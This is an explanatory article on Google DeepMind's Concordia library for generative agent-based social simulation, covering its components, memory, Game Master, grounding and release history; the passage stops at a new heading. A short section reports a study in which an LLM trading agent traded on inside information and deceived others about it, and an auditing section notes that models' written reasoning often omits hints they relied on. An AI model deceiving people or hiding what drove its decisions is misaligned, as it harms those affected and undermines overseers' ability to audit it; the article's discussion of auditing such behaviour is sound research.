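# Concordia: how DeepMind's library for simulating societies of language-model agents works and how it changed

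## What Concordia is and why it was built

Concordia is an open-source Python library from Google DeepMind for simulating groups of people. A large language model (LLM), a model trained to continue text, simulates both the people and the world around them. DeepMind released Concordia in December 2023 for social science experiments and for testing digital services, such as phone apps, on simulated users.

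Suppose Alice, a simulated person, is out of milk. Concordia prompts an LLM with some of Alice's memories and her present circumstances, and asks what she does next. The LLM answers that Alice walks to the grocery store to buy milk. Another part of the program, the Game Master, treats this as an attempt and determines what actually happens, usually by prompting an LLM as well. Alice might reach the store and meet Bob in the cereal aisle. The Game Master then tells each person what he or she would notice. Alice observes Bob, Bob observes Alice, and Carol, who is at home, observes nothing. If Alice tries to spend more money than she has, the Game Master can refuse the purchase and tell her so. All these messages are in ordinary English.

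Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues introduced Concordia in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023). They called this kind of simulation a generative agent-based model, a name that distinguishes it from older agent-based models.

### What ordinary agent-based models leave out

An ordinary agent-based model consists of many simple individuals in a shared environment. The modeller writes a rule for the individuals (for example, a household moves when too few of its neighbours resemble it), runs the model, and observes the pattern that forms across the town. Social and natural scientists have used this method for decades, but Vezhnevets and colleagues thought it had stayed too abstract to be as useful as it could be. Their example is the management of shared natural resources. Behavioural economists know a good deal about how people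 actually make decisions, and institutional economists know about the rules under which communities govern a fishery or a forest. Modellers rarely combine the two in one model, although they probably need both to tell whether an intervention will help.

In a later paper on the library's redesign, Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*, blamed simplifying assumptions: the agents are often plain reward-maximisers and the environment a handful of variables. (They also write "actor" where the first paper has "agent", because they expect "agent" to become the name of a kind of tech product. The meaning is the same.)

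Social constructionists hold that norms, roles and institutions exist through people's shared understanding of them, and that these institutions in turn shape how people understand themselves. Critics complained that such theories had no concrete implementation that made predictions. The 2023 Concordia paper argues that one was hard to build when the only ways to make an agent act were to have it maximise something or to hand-code its rules.

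Researchers can instead build agents on an LLM, which has imperfect common sense, some ability to reason and plan, and a grasp of what words mean. These agents can talk to one another and respond to new situations without new rules. The LLM has also learned a great deal about how different kinds of people live, and a prompt can ask it to play one of them. It also lets the Game Master, which runs the environment, improvise the details of a town, so the researcher only has to program the mechanics that matter to the question.

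The drawback is that the simulated people also inherit the LLM's culture. Vezhnevets and colleagues note that if the people who produced that culture share a bias, the simulated people will share it. Inheriting the culture is partly the purpose of a model of social construction, but it is a source of error in a forecast of how a particular town would vote.

### What "grounding" means here

An LLM can easily describe a man paying for a car with money he does not have. Concordia is meant to prevent such errors through grounding, which here means keeping the actions that agents express in free text consistent with a state of the world that the simulation tracks. Elsewhere in AI research, grounding often means connecting language with perception.

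The state may be physical, social or digital. In a physical setting, the Game Master checks whether an action is plausible. In a small-town election, it counts the votes and follows the voting procedure. In a digital setting, it turns a sentence about Alice scheduling a meeting into a call to a real or simulated calendar program, which records the meeting. A grounded variable is a quantity that the simulation tracks explicitly and checks actions against. Researchers choose these variables for each experiment according to what it needs to track, such as the number of lobsters in a study of a lobster fishery.

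Vezhnevets and colleagues describe degrees of grounding, from hard-coded guardrails to whatever the Game Master's LLM generates. Even a number stored in Python may change because of how an LLM interprets events. The release notes indexed in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gdm-concordia* (2025) list a better prompt for calculating inventories in version 1.6.0 and an option in version 1.8.0 that prevents inventory quantities from increasing. Anyone reading a result from Concordia therefore needs to know which quantities were enforced by code and which were worked out by an LLM.

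### Where the design came from

The Game Master comes from tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons. One participant, the Game Master, narrates the world and plays its minor characters, while the others say what their own characters try to do. Rules, dice and written records constrain the story. For example, a character whose health points run out dies, however well the player was telling the story. Vezhnevets and colleagues wanted this combination of rules and the freedom to try any action that a player can put into words.

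Concordia's developers modeled their agents on those of Joon Sung Park and colleagues, whose *Generative Agents* (2023) had put LLM-driven characters into a small simulated community. An LLM can take in only a limited amount of text at once, too little to cover everything that has happened to a character, so Park's agents kept their experiences in an associative memory, a store of text records that a program can search by similarity of meaning. Concordia adopted this memory, but its developers wanted more flexibility in how an agent gets from its memory to its next action. An economic simulation could then give its agents a module for their finances, and a health study could give them one for hunger or stress. Park's simulation was also an encouraging precedent because information had spread from character to character although nobody had programmed it to.

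Concordia's account of why a simulated person acts as they do comes from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen, who distinguished two ways of justifying a decision. Under a logic of consequence, people ask which action will turn out best. Under a logic of appropriateness, they ask what a person like them does in a situation like this one. For example, a juror might turn up at court because that is what jurors do. March and Olsen held that people generally act as though they follow the logic of appropriateness.

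Vezhnevets and colleagues add the hypothesis that an LLM trained on a vast amount of human culture can answer the question of appropriateness realistically enough if the prompt supplies the person's history. They cite other researchers' findings that LLMs can reflect the attitudes of particular groups and show some of the same biases as people in economic experiments. These findings support the hypothesis only indirectly, and most of the design depends on it.

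### No reward and no utility function

The Concordia paper argues twice that its agents do not optimise anything, once for machine-learning researchers and once for economists.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward from outside, and adjusts itself to collect more of it. A researcher who wants a certain behaviour has to express it as a reward. A Concordia agent needs no reward, because the researcher shapes its behaviour by describing its social position and circumstances. The agent changes over time as new events and conversations change those descriptions, but the LLM stays the same. The agent may well have a goal, such as making money or getting famous, but the goal is a phrase in a prompt and can shift with the situation.

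Concordia's agents and the rational actor of economics both think ahead, but Vezhnevets and colleagues call the resemblance misleading. The rational actor imagines the futures that would follow from different actions, scores each with a utility function, and takes the action that leads to the best one. The LLM predicts how a text continues, and nothing in the basic design ranks futures. A prompt to simulate an economist may produce a calculating egoist, which they compare to experiments in which economics students behaved more selfishly than others, but they insist that there is no utility function "under the hood". They hope to avoid game theory's requirement that researchers know or assume how everyone's choices combine into payoffs before the modelling starts. That requirement is sometimes reasonable, but less so when the payoffs are part of what the researcher wants to find out.

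The claim needs some qualification. The paper points out that a builder could add a component that runs a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and that LLMs can do something like reward maximisation within a prompt when the task fits into text. Researchers can also score agents from outside, and Ecosyste.ms lists a component for computing payoffs as early as version 1.4.0. The argument also considers only how an agent picks its actions, not how the LLM was trained. Developers commonly train LLMs with reinforcement learning after the initial training on text, so a reward has often shaped the model before Concordia sends it a prompt, and it is too simple to call such a model a predictor of internet text.

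The absence of a utility function does not make the agents safe either. Much of the theory about dangerous AI concerns powerful systems that choose actions for their consequences. The authors think a good deal of it may not apply to agents like theirs, but they add in a footnote that powerful generative agents would not necessarily be safer. An agent that does what a person in its role would do will sometimes cheat, because people in that role sometimes cheat. In a 2023 experiment by Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues, which the authors discuss, an LLM agent in the role of an employee at a trading firm traded on inside information and deceived others about it.

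To help with this, Concordia leaves a readable trail of the text that led to a decision. An auditor can use it to find the LLM call where the decision went wrong, but can't tell why the LLM answered as it did. In the same discussion, the paper suggests more hopefully that agents with a subtle understanding of social life could be safe and stay in line with current norms. It gives no evidence for this, and the footnote seems more reliable.

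### What a simulation can show about real people

If a simulated village manages its fishery better after the researcher changes a rule, Vezhnevets and colleagues treat the result as a prediction that the same change would have the same effect in the real world. The prediction is sometimes quantitative, but more often it is a claim that a certain mechanism may exist. It may be wrong, and they thought the young field's highest priority should be to find the conditions under which such predictions hold.

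They rank the evidence as medical researchers do. Evidence that something works in real life is strongest, followed by rigorous experiments in a laboratory or clinic, then observational data. Agreement with existing theory ranks lower still, as when prices in a simulated market move in line with textbook demand curves. How strong the evidence must be depends on the use. Weak evidence is enough for a simulation that only helps to decide which pilot study to run first, but not for one that guides decisions with real consequences.

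The best test of a simulation is to compare it with how real people behave in the situation it models, using data that could not have influenced the model or its design. When that is impossible or unethical, Concordia's developers fall back on weaker checks. It is easier to show that one model is better than another than to show that either deserves trust. Because LLMs are sensitive to wording, researchers should vary the phrasing of their prompts and the incidental details of the story to check whether these changes affect the results. They should also measure how faithfully the LLM imitates the group they are studying for each research question, because success on one topic does not carry over to the next. And they should make few modelling choices, and general ones, because complicated models tend to fail outside the conditions they were built for. This last recommendation conflicts slightly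 with the method's appeal, which is its rich detail.

The Concordia paper leaves three problems unsolved. One is contamination. An LLM has read many papers on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard game about cooperation and betrayal, so its behavior in that game may reflect those papers. Many researchers believe that using a different story with the same incentives avoids this problem. Contamination also makes tests against past results less reliable, since an LLM that correctly "predicts" the result of a famous experiment may have read about it.

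Another problem is stereotypes. An LLM may reproduce what people say about a group rather than how its members live, and the authors expect this to be worse for minorities. They also suggest that simulations could help researchers study people they rarely reach, such as those who write on the internet but trust others too little to answer a pollster. But these are also the people about whom there is the least independent data, which makes stereotypes about them harder to catch.

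The last problem is the level of detail. A researcher may want to simulate a particular person rather than just a member of a group, and the paper leaves open how to validate a model of a specific individual.

The 2023 paper does not compare the agents' behaviour with that of humans, and it leaves even the question of whether an agent shows a personality trait given in its backstory to later work. The 2025 paper lists predictive validity as one aim a researcher may choose, but does not test it either. It does note that some people use the library for other reasons, to generate stories or compare AI systems, and for them the ladder matters much less.

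### Authors and versions

Alexander Sasha Vezhnevets, a staff research scientist at Google DeepMind, is first author of both papers, with nine co-authors in 2023 and eight in 2025. Joel Leibo is last author of both. John Agapiou was second author in 2023 but is not an author of the 2025 paper.

Leibo, however, made the most changes to the code. By 17 June 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, he had made 371 of the 885 recorded changes, Vezhnevets 228 and Agapiou 156. Of the 24 releases up to August 2025, Leibo published 16, Agapiou seven and Vezhnevets one. These counts are a crude measure of who came up with which ideas, but they are reason enough not to treat the library as one man's design.

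In the abstract of a September 2025 talk, *Concordia, a multi-actor generative agent based modelling system*, Vezhnevets (2025) puts the separation between engineering and design at the core of the framework. Engineering produces reusable components, and design combines and configures them. He lists reinforcement learning among the fields he has worked in and "computational social construction" among his current interests. The library's argument moves in roughly the same way, from reinforcement learning to social construction.

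The package first appeared on PyPI, the public index of Python software, on 5 December 2023. Version 1.0.0 followed on GitHub on 8 December, and version 1.7.0 is dated 3 September 2024. Google DeepMind's *Releases* (2026) dates version 2.0.0 to 4 July 2025 and version 2.4.0 to 6 March 2026. The PyPI page, Google DeepMind's *Concordia*, still listed 2.4.0 as the current release in late November 2026.

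## How agents remember, reason and act

A Concordia agent stores its past as text and describes its present state in a few short statements. The LLM receives only these statements when it chooses the agent's next action. This mechanism is clearest in the original agent of December 2023. Later versions reorganised the code around it and changed what agents retrieve from memory.

### One step of the original agent

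The Game Master sends the agent an observation, such as "Bob walks into the pub", and the agent immediately adds it to its associative memory. To make this memory searchable, users must supply a text embedder, a program that turns any text into a fixed-length list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so a query about a crash can find a record about a damaged car.

Components then read the memory. Each one covers a single aspect of the agent or its circumstances and holds text called its state, such as "Alice is at work". To update its state, a component usually retrieves records and prompts the LLM to summarise them or draw a conclusion. It can also read the states of other components. A planning component, for example, can compare a new observation with the agent's goal and rewrite a plan that no longer works. Some components don't need an LLM. A hunger component can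 use ordinary Python code to work out how much the agent has eaten and how long ago.

When the Game Master asks for an action, the agent joins the states into one text, adds the question, and sends the result to the LLM. The question comes in an action specification, which also sets whether the answer must be free text, a choice from a list, or a number. The agent may receive several observations before it has to act.

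### The two equations

Vezhnevets and colleagues write this procedure as two random draws from an LLM. The first produces the action:

$$a_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^a(\mathbf{z}_t)) \qquad (1)$$

Here $t$ is the time step and $a_t$ is the text of the action at that step. The set $\mathbf{z}_t = \{z_t^i\}_i$ contains the states of all the components, with $i$ picking out one of them. The LLM is $p$, a probability distribution over the texts that could follow a prompt. The dot stands for the text still to come, the vertical bar means "given", and $\sim$ means "is a random sample from". Finally, $f^a$ is a formatting function that turns the states into a prompt. In the simplest case it just puts them one after another. (The superscript $a$ is a label for "action", not a power.)

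The second equation updates a component:

$$z^i_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid f^i(\mathbf{z}_t, \mathbf{m}_t)) \qquad (2)$$

The memory $\mathbf{m}_t$ is the set of all texts recorded up to step $t$. At each step, the agent adds the set of new observations $\mathbf{o}_t$ to its memory, so $\mathbf{m}_t = \mathbf{m}_{t-1} \cup \mathbf{o}_t$. Each component has its own formatting function $f^i$, which builds a prompt from the memory and the current states. In the equation, every component updates after every action, but a designer can update some less often to save LLM calls or to keep a trait such as the agent's self-image stable.

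Both equations have the same form and differ only in that the Game Master treats the output of equation 1 as an attempt to act in the world. Vezhnevets and colleagues therefore also describe an agent as a special kind of component, and components as sub-agents. They compare this to Marvin Minsky's picture of the mind as a society.

Equation 1 does not include the memory, so the memory can influence an action only through the components. This saves space in the prompt and lets the researcher decide what thinking comes between experience and behaviour. For example, in the psychologist Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour, what people do depends on their attitude to an action, whether they think others would approve of it, and how easy they expect it to be. One component could list possible actions, and three more could each assess those actions on one of these factors. The combined assessments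 would serve as the agent's intention. A researcher could then compare the agent's behaviour with human data, change one step in the reasoning, and compare again.

An agent cannot act on a memory that its components fail to retrieve. If Alice's memory contains the fact that Bob is broke, but no component's query finds it, she will behave as though she had never heard it.

### An example: the snowed-in pub

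In Google DeepMind's introductory example, four friends are stuck in a snowed-in pub and two are arguing about a crashed car. The agents have three components, one for each question that March and Olsen thought people answer when deciding what to do. Concordia's *Changelog* (2024) calls the components situation perception, self perception and person by situation. The details and wording that follow are illustrative.

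Alice lent Bob her car and he crashed it. Her memory includes the records "Bob drove Alice's car into a wall on Friday", "Carol was in the car with Bob" and "Alice paid for Carol's lamp after breaking it". She now observes: "Bob says the ice was to blame and he won't pay for the repair." The components produce these states:

| Component | Question | State |
|---|---|---|
| Situation perception | What kind of situation is this? | Alice is stuck in a pub with her friends, and Bob is refusing to pay for the damage to her car. |
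| Self perception | What kind of person is Alice? | Alice pays for what she breaks and expects her friends to do the same. |
| Person by situation | What would someone like Alice do here? | Someone like Alice would press Bob to pay but avoid a shouting match, because nobody can leave. |

The agent joins them and adds the question:

> Alice is stuck in a pub with her friends, and Bob is refusing to pay for the damage to her car. Alice pays for what she breaks and expects her friends to do the same. Someone like Alice would press Bob to pay but avoid a shouting match, because nobody can leave. What does Alice do in the next ten minutes?

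The LLM's answer is "Alice asks Carol to tell everyone how the crash happened." The Game Master decides whether Carol explains. Suppose she says that Bob was looking at his phone. Alice's memory stores this, and at the next update her situation perception might become "Carol has contradicted Bob's story in front of everyone". Her self perception would probably stay the same.

The example also shows a timing problem. The person-by-situation answer depends on the answers to the other two questions, but equation 2 computes every new state from the old ones. The 2023 code also ran the updates at the same time, with no guaranteed order, because waiting for the LLM was the slowest part of a simulation. Alice could therefore be deciding how to respond to a situation that had already changed. Users who needed a fixed order could wrap the components in another one that updated them in sequence. Version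 1.2.0 made updates pass down automatically to any components inside another component, and version 1.3.0 limited each component to one update per time step, which saved many LLM calls.

### Rebuilding the agent as an entity

In version 1.7.0, the developers introduced a new type of agent and component and renamed the old agent class "deprecated". In their 2025 paper, Vezhnevets and colleagues describe the new design as the entity-component pattern, which is common in video games. An entity is a named container, and everything it can do comes from its components.

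This is composition, which programmers contrast with inheritance. A programmer using inheritance might define a class for people and then more specific classes for hungry people and for traders. A hungry trader needs yet another class, and a change to the class for people can break all the others. With composition, the programmer makes a hungry trader by putting a hunger component and an account book into the same entity.

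The 2023 agent already worked partly in this way, but its class also contained the memory and the code that turned the states into an action. The developers took the memory out of the class in version 1.5.0 and moved the action code into a component in version 1.7.0. According to the current README, *A library for generative social simulation*, components contain all of an entity's logic, chains of thought and memory operations. In version 2.0.0, the Game Master became an entity too.

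An entity can have many context components but exactly one acting component. The reason for this limit is that an actor takes one action per step, and since a step can last a second or a year, it excludes little. The engine, the loop that runs the simulation, makes two kinds of call on an entity. A call to observe works as follows:

1. `pre_observe` gives every component the new observation. Alice's memory component can store Carol's remark at this point.
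2. `post_observe` gives the components a chance to respond after that, for example by updating a summary.

A call to act has three stages:

1. `pre_act` gives the action specification to all the context components, which work in parallel and return their text.
2. The acting component combines these texts with the request and returns one action.
3. `post_act` tells the components what the entity decided to do, so that they can react. One might record that Alice has asked Carol for her account.

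A programmer only has to write the methods a component needs. Most components have either the observation methods or the action methods, but not both.

In the 2023 interface, by contrast, a component had an `update()` method that rewrote its text at regular intervals and a `state()` method that returned it. Neither received the question that the agent was about to answer, so "How much would you pay?" and "What do you say to Bob?" drew on the same text. With `pre_act`, a component can return different material for different questions, although many still ignore the question. The new interface also lets one component request another's text while the entity is preparing to act, which helps with the timing problem in the pub. (Since version 2.0.0, components also have a method called `get_state()`. In spite of its name, it does not do the job of the old `state()`: it returns the data needed to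 save and restore the component.)

The first acting component joined the texts, as the old agent had done. Later ones include a puppet component and one that produces images as well as text. Separating the decision from the context makes experiments easier. A researcher can keep Alice's memories and self-image and change only how she decides. If an agent keeps failing at negotiation, the researcher can replace its planning component and see whether the failures stop.

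Small choices in the acting component can also distort data. Until version 2.2.0, in January 2026, the standard acting component returned 0.0 when the simulation needed a number and the LLM's reply could not be read as one. If Alice was asked what she would accept for the car and the LLM replied with a sentence, the data would show a price of zero. Google DeepMind changed this value to "nan", the usual code for "not a number".

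The 2025 paper calls a component a "module of data", but this describes a strict entity-component-system better than it describes Concordia. In AgentECS's *Core Concepts*, the guide to another framework for language-model agents, an entity is only an identifier, components are pure data, and separate functions called systems contain all the behaviour. A system for hunger would apply the same rule to every entity that has hunger data. Concordia's engine takes the place of a system only in that it calls `observe` and `act`. The hunger component itself contains the rule for hunger, along with any LLM calls. This makes a component easy to move from one agent to another, but a reader may have to open several components to find out how they affect each other. Silisocs' *Concordia Migration Log* records that its developers removed `pre_act`, `post_act` and other Concordia-style structures that had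 made their own simulator's code harder to extend and explain.

### What changed in memory

Park and colleagues' agents ranked records by recency, importance and similarity to the query. A widely used Concordia component called AllSimilarMemories did the same until version 1.8.3, released on 8 October 2024. In that version, the developers removed the weighting for recency and importance so that the component would do what its name suggests, and they warned in the *Changelog* that many agents might behave differently. When Alice's component searches for damage to cars, an old remark about a scratched bumper can now rank above Friday's crash if its wording is closer to the query. Results from before and after this release may therefore not be comparable, even if the user's own code is the same.

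The clock became optional for entities and components in version 2.0.0. Earlier components selected observations by simulated time, for example to summarise those from the last 24 hours. In a bargaining game that has rounds but no clock, an agent can read its last few observations instead.

In version 2.4.0, Google DeepMind removed the relevant-memories component from the basic agent because it "does not really help here" and can cause confusion, especially in simulations without a concrete sense of time. Without a date, a memory of last year's quarrel can read like part of today's. The release notes include no measurements, so it is unclear how much the component had hurt or in which simulations. Searching by meaning was the reason for adopting an associative memory, which the library still has, and users can add a component that searches it. Users who expect the basic agent to recall something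 from long ago should first check what it retrieves.

The developers also changed what goes into the memory. In January 2024 they made the three components in the pub example save their states as memories whenever those states changed. An agent could then retrieve its own interpretations along with the events. If Alice concluded that Bob was a liar, that conclusion would stay in her memory even after Carol had cleared him. In version 1.3.0 the developers restricted the observation components to real observations, which keeps interpretations out of that part of the prompt.

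The same version blocked duplicate memories. The developers later found that this discarded identical actions from different rounds, which left the Game Master working from old data. If Bob refused to pay in two successive rounds, for example, the memory would hold only one refusal. Version 2.3.0 therefore added an option to allow duplicates and turned it on for the Game Master in the standard simulation.

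### Can an auditor find the cause of a bad action?

In 2023 Vezhnevets and colleagues proposed a way to find the source of an agent's bad behaviour. The simulation stores the component states $\mathbf{z}_t$ and the action $a_t$ at every step, and a human auditor judges whether the action was reasonable given the states. If the action was unreasonable, the problem is in the LLM, and developers can add the case to its training data. If it was reasonable, the problem is in the components, and the auditor can alter them until the source becomes clear.

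Suppose Alice smashes Bob's phone. If her components describe a patient woman who hates scenes, the auditor blames the LLM. If her self-perception component describes her as violent when angry, the action fits, and the auditor checks how that component produced its description.

The paper describes no trial of this method. Its advantage is that the prompt contains everything the simulation told the LLM about Alice when it chose her action. But the LLM and the components are not fully separate, because the same LLM usually wrote the components' states (equation 2). If Alice's self perception is wrong, the LLM may have misread good records, the search may have missed the ones that mattered, or the designer may have asked a poor question. The auditor has to repeat the test on the call that wrote the self perception, and perhaps on the calls before it. This requires a log of each prompt as well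 as the final states. The developers added detailed logs of agents and components in January 2024, and a more structured kind in version 2.3.0, but left the latter off by default.

The faulty call itself stays opaque, but Vezhnevets and colleagues think finding it makes the problem much easier to manage, because a designer can add safeguards there. For example, the agent could draft several plans and criticise them on moral and legal grounds.

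An action can also fit the written states without resulting from them, which I think is a more basic problem if the method is meant to identify causes.

The 2023 paper draws a parallel with patients whose brain halves have been surgically disconnected. One half can start an action for a reason the other half never received. When asked to explain the action, these patients make up a reason and state it confidently. The paper also notes that an LLM can follow a routine that exists only in its weights and isn't stated in any component.

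A model's written reasoning can look complete and still leave out what decided its answer, which is a reason for caution here. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues of models trained by reinforcement learning to reason in writing before they answer. When these models relied on a hint, they mentioned it less than 20% of the time.

The result does not transfer directly to Concordia, where the component states are part of the prompt for a separate call. The auditor would see a hint in that prompt. But each state is an LLM's answer and may leave out what led to it. The LLM that chooses the action may also respond to the order of the sentences or to Alice's name rather than to the statement the auditor finds most telling. If the LLM reasons privately before it replies, the component states do not include that reasoning.

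Editing the record is therefore a better test than reading it. The auditor can delete the sentence about Alice's temper, rerun the call many times, since the LLM's answers vary, and count how often she still smashes the phone. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* uses a similar method on single models, inserting errors into their reasoning to see whether the later output changes. Concordia's components make such edits easy, but Vezhnevets and colleagues suggest them only after the auditor has judged the action reasonable. An auditor who blames the LLM needs these edits just as much, because an action that looks out of character may still depend on a sentence that seemed irrelevant.

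## How the Game Master runs the world and keeps it consistent

When Alice asks Carol to describe the crash, the Game Master determines whether Carol answers, who hears her and what else changes. In the 2023 design by Vezhnevets and colleagues, it repeatedly answers four questions:

1. What is the state of the world?
2. Given that state, what event results from the players' activity?
3. What do the players observe of the event?
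4. What effect does the event have on the grounded variables?

The original Game Master is structured much like an agent, with an associative memory and a set of components. Its components describe the world, for example where people are, what they own and how many votes each candidate has. It also has to settle conflicts, such as two agents trying to take the same chair.

### From attempt to event to observation

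The Game Master answers the second question by sampling from the LLM:

$$e_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^e(\mathbf{z}_t), a_t) \qquad (3)$$

The action $a_t$ is what the agent attempted, and $\mathbf{z}_t$ now contains the states of the Game Master's own components. The formatting function $f^e$ turns those states into a prompt. The result, $e_t$, is the event statement, a sentence such as "Alice went to the grocery store and met Bob in the cereal aisle". The Game Master produces one for every attempt by any agent, adds it to its memory, and updates its components using equation 2. It then produces the observations:

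$$\mathbf{o}^i_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid f^o(\mathbf{z}_{t+1})) \qquad (4)$$

In this equation $i$ indexes players, whereas in equation 2 it indexed components. The function $f^o$ builds the prompt for the observation. If the Game Master judges that a player did not notice the event, it sends that player nothing.

The event statement does not appear in equation 4, so it affects what players observe only through the updated components. The right-hand side is also the same for every player, so it is unclear why Alice and Bob should notice different things. In the code, however, each component has a `partial_state` method that takes a player's name and returns only what that player may know. For Alice, for instance, a location component returns her own location but not Bob's.

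In the 2023 code, one player's turn goes as follows:

1. The Game Master calls `update` and then `partial_state` on each component, and sends the player the results as observations.
2. It calls `act` on the player and receives the attempted action.
3. It passes the attempt to the components through `update_before_event`.
4. It collects the components' states, and the LLM works through a series of intermediate questions before writing the event statement.
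5. It passes the event statement to the components through `update_after_event`. They can now change grounded variables and send observations to other players.
6. It calls `terminate_episode`, which lets any component end the simulation.

Players act in a random order, and the clock advances either after each turn or after everyone has acted. A component can use any ordinary modelling tool, such as a differential equation for a fish stock, as long as it can express its state in words.

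### A buyer with three coins

The first release of Concordia demonstrated the inventory component with a scenario called "Magic Beans for sale", in which agents trade beans for money. The numbers, wording and strict check in this example are illustrative.

Alice has 3 coins and no beans. Bob has 2 coins and 6 beans. Alice's action is "Alice pays Bob 5 coins for a magic bean."

| Stage | Ordinary code | LLM | What the agents learn |
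|---|---|---|---|
| Before the turn | Stores both balances | Nothing | Alice: "You have 3 coins and no beans." |
| Attempt | Finds that 5 is more than 3 and marks the payment as invalid | Writes Alice's action and extracts the price from it | Nothing yet |
| Event | Adds the failed check to the Game Master's prompt | Writes "Alice tries to buy a bean from Bob, but the sale falls through." | Nothing yet |
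| After the event | Leaves both balances unchanged | Judges who noticed the event | Alice: "You cannot pay 5 coins because you have only 3." Bob: "Alice tried to buy a bean, but the sale fell through." |

Alice then offers 3 coins. If the sale goes through, she has no coins and 1 bean, and Bob has 5 coins and 5 beans. But because it is Alice's turn, the Game Master's LLM may accept on Bob's behalf. Version 1.2.0 let the Game Master consider the agency of inactive players, according to the release notes on Ecosyste.ms.

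Now suppose that no code checks the payment. The only safeguard is the sentence "Alice has 3 coins" in the Game Master's prompt. If the LLM still writes that Bob took the 5 coins, subtracting them leaves Alice with −2. A rule that no balance may fall below zero leaves her with 0, but Bob now has 7, so the total number of coins in the world rises from 5 to 7. To prevent this, the code has to treat the payment as a single transfer that happens in full or not at all.

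The released inventory component also used an LLM to work out quantities, so it could still get a balance wrong. The later option that stops quantities from increasing would have blocked Bob's two extra coins, but also the three he earned, so it only suits simulations in which people use things up. Version 2.1.0 added a separate marketplace component for trade between buyers and sellers.

Researchers outside DeepMind have relied on the Game Master to very different degrees. *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (Dizaji, 2024) simulated six people who traded wood, stone and iron and built houses. A component added to the Game Master tracked their inventories, houses, skills, votes and taxes. The Game Master also set the taxes, with instructions to favour either productivity or equality, and under one of the three systems of government it, rather than the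 citizens, ranked the resources for investment. Because the same LLM-driven program ran the simulation and acted as the government, it is hard to separate the effects of a political system from the tendencies of the LLM. Dizaji calls the work exploratory and says the findings need further evaluation.

In *Towards LLM-Agents That Play Dungeons & Dragons Using Iterative Prompting* (2025), Joshi, Ajmeri and O'Hara prompted the Game Master to check actions against the game's rules, track the state of the world and keep it consistent. Its listed components cover memories, player status, conversations and the effects of events, but none is a dedicated counter for hit points or equipment, so the LLM had to track these by reading text.

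### Games within games and the simulated phone

Some activities need more detail than the rest of the simulation. In a fishing village, the main Game Master might advance the clock an hour at a time, which is too coarse for a study of how people fish. One of its components can detect that someone is fishing and start a second Game Master with a faster clock. The second Game Master plays out the trip with the agents involved, then returns its memories and control to the main one. The conversations in the first examples worked the same way.

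The simulated phone is also a nested game. Suppose Alice "uses her phone to schedule a meeting with Bob". A component of the main Game Master examines every event for phone use. When it finds this one, it starts a PhoneGameMaster, which has access only to Alice and her phone. A further part, the PhoneUniverse, turns the sentence into a program call:

1. It prompts the LLM to choose from the apps and functions on Alice's phone. The LLM picks the calendar's function for adding a meeting.
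2. It prompts the LLM for the function's arguments, in this case "Bob".
3. It runs the function, which records the meeting.
4. It adds a notification if one is needed.
5. It returns control to the PhoneGameMaster, in case Alice wants to do something else on the phone.

A developer writes an app as a Python class and marks the functions that agents may use. Concordia describes these functions to the LLM in English, based on the developer's comments and the argument types. The agents' phones share each app, so Alice and Bob use the same calendar, and the records of what they do on it are stored outside the associative memory.

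A function limits what the simulation can record because it accepts only certain arguments. The toy calendar in the 2023 paper has a function that takes only a participant's name. If Alice asks for a meeting on Thursday at noon, the function cannot record the time.

Vezhnevets and colleagues describe four ways to represent an app, which differ in realism:

| Representation | What happens | Limitation |
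|---|---|---|
| Description only | The log states that Bob planned a trip in a travel app | No function runs, so Bob cannot send anyone an invitation |
| Simple simulated app | Code adds, removes and reads meetings in a small calendar | The app does only what the developer programmed |
| LLM as the app | An LLM plays a search engine or trip planner | The results may be invented |
| Real service | The simulation calls the actual app or search engine | Results depend on a service outside the researcher's control |

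A simple calendar written in code records meetings more reliably than an LLM simulating a sophisticated calendar, so more realism does not always mean better grounding.

### The Game Master as an entity

In 2023 the Game Master contained the loop that ran the simulation. A researcher who wanted all the agents to act at once had to change the same class that decided whether an agent could afford a purchase. In version 2.0.0, Google DeepMind (2026) made the Game Master an entity and moved the loop into a separate engine.

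The Game Master now responds to `observe` and `act`, as Alice does. Separate components choose who acts next, produce observations, resolve attempted actions and end the simulation. A researcher can therefore put a strict rule in the component that resolves actions and let an LLM invent the scenery in another. Since version 2.3.0, users of the standard simulation can also give the Game Master a different LLM from the players', such as a more capable one.

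The engine determines when all this happens. The release notes and the 2025 paper by Vezhnevets and colleagues describe three kinds:

| Engine | Timing | Typical use | Main risk to consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | One entity acts at a time, in a fixed order or one chosen by the Game Master | Dialogue | The Game Master may choose someone who does not exist |
| Simultaneous | All entities submit actions in the same step | A market where everyone places orders together | Actions may conflict |
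| Asynchronous | Entities act at any time, independently of one another | Social media | An entity may act on a state that has just changed |

Suppose Bob has one bean left, and Alice and Carol both try to buy it. With the sequential engine, Alice's purchase is complete before Carol's turn, so there is none left for Carol. With the simultaneous engine, the Game Master receives both offers and has to choose between them. With the asynchronous engine, the program may check Bob's stock for Carol before it has recorded Alice's purchase, in which case Bob sells the same bean twice.

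Programmers usually prevent this with a lock, which makes one operation wait until another has finished. In version 2.4.0, the developers removed a lock from the asynchronous engine because they wanted the Game Master to handle this protection. Their forum component for social media simulations includes it, but anyone who writes a new component for this engine has to add it themselves.

Sources differ on when the asynchronous engine became available. The July 2025 paper says the framework supports fully asynchronous operation, but the notes for version 2.0.0, from the same month, list only the other two engines. Google DeepMind lists the asynchronous engine as an addition in version 2.4.0, released on 6 March 2026. The paper may describe unreleased code or a plan. A study that used a release before 2.4.0 probably did not have this engine.

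The trade-off between speed and consistency existed before Concordia had engines. The 2023 code had an option to run players' turns concurrently, which made simulations much faster but often caused inconsistencies. Vezhnevets and colleagues told users to try the option at their own risk, and the developers removed it in version 1.8.0 because it was unused.

### Where grounding failed

The release notes usually describe a fix in one line. They show what kinds of mistakes the developers found but give no error rates.

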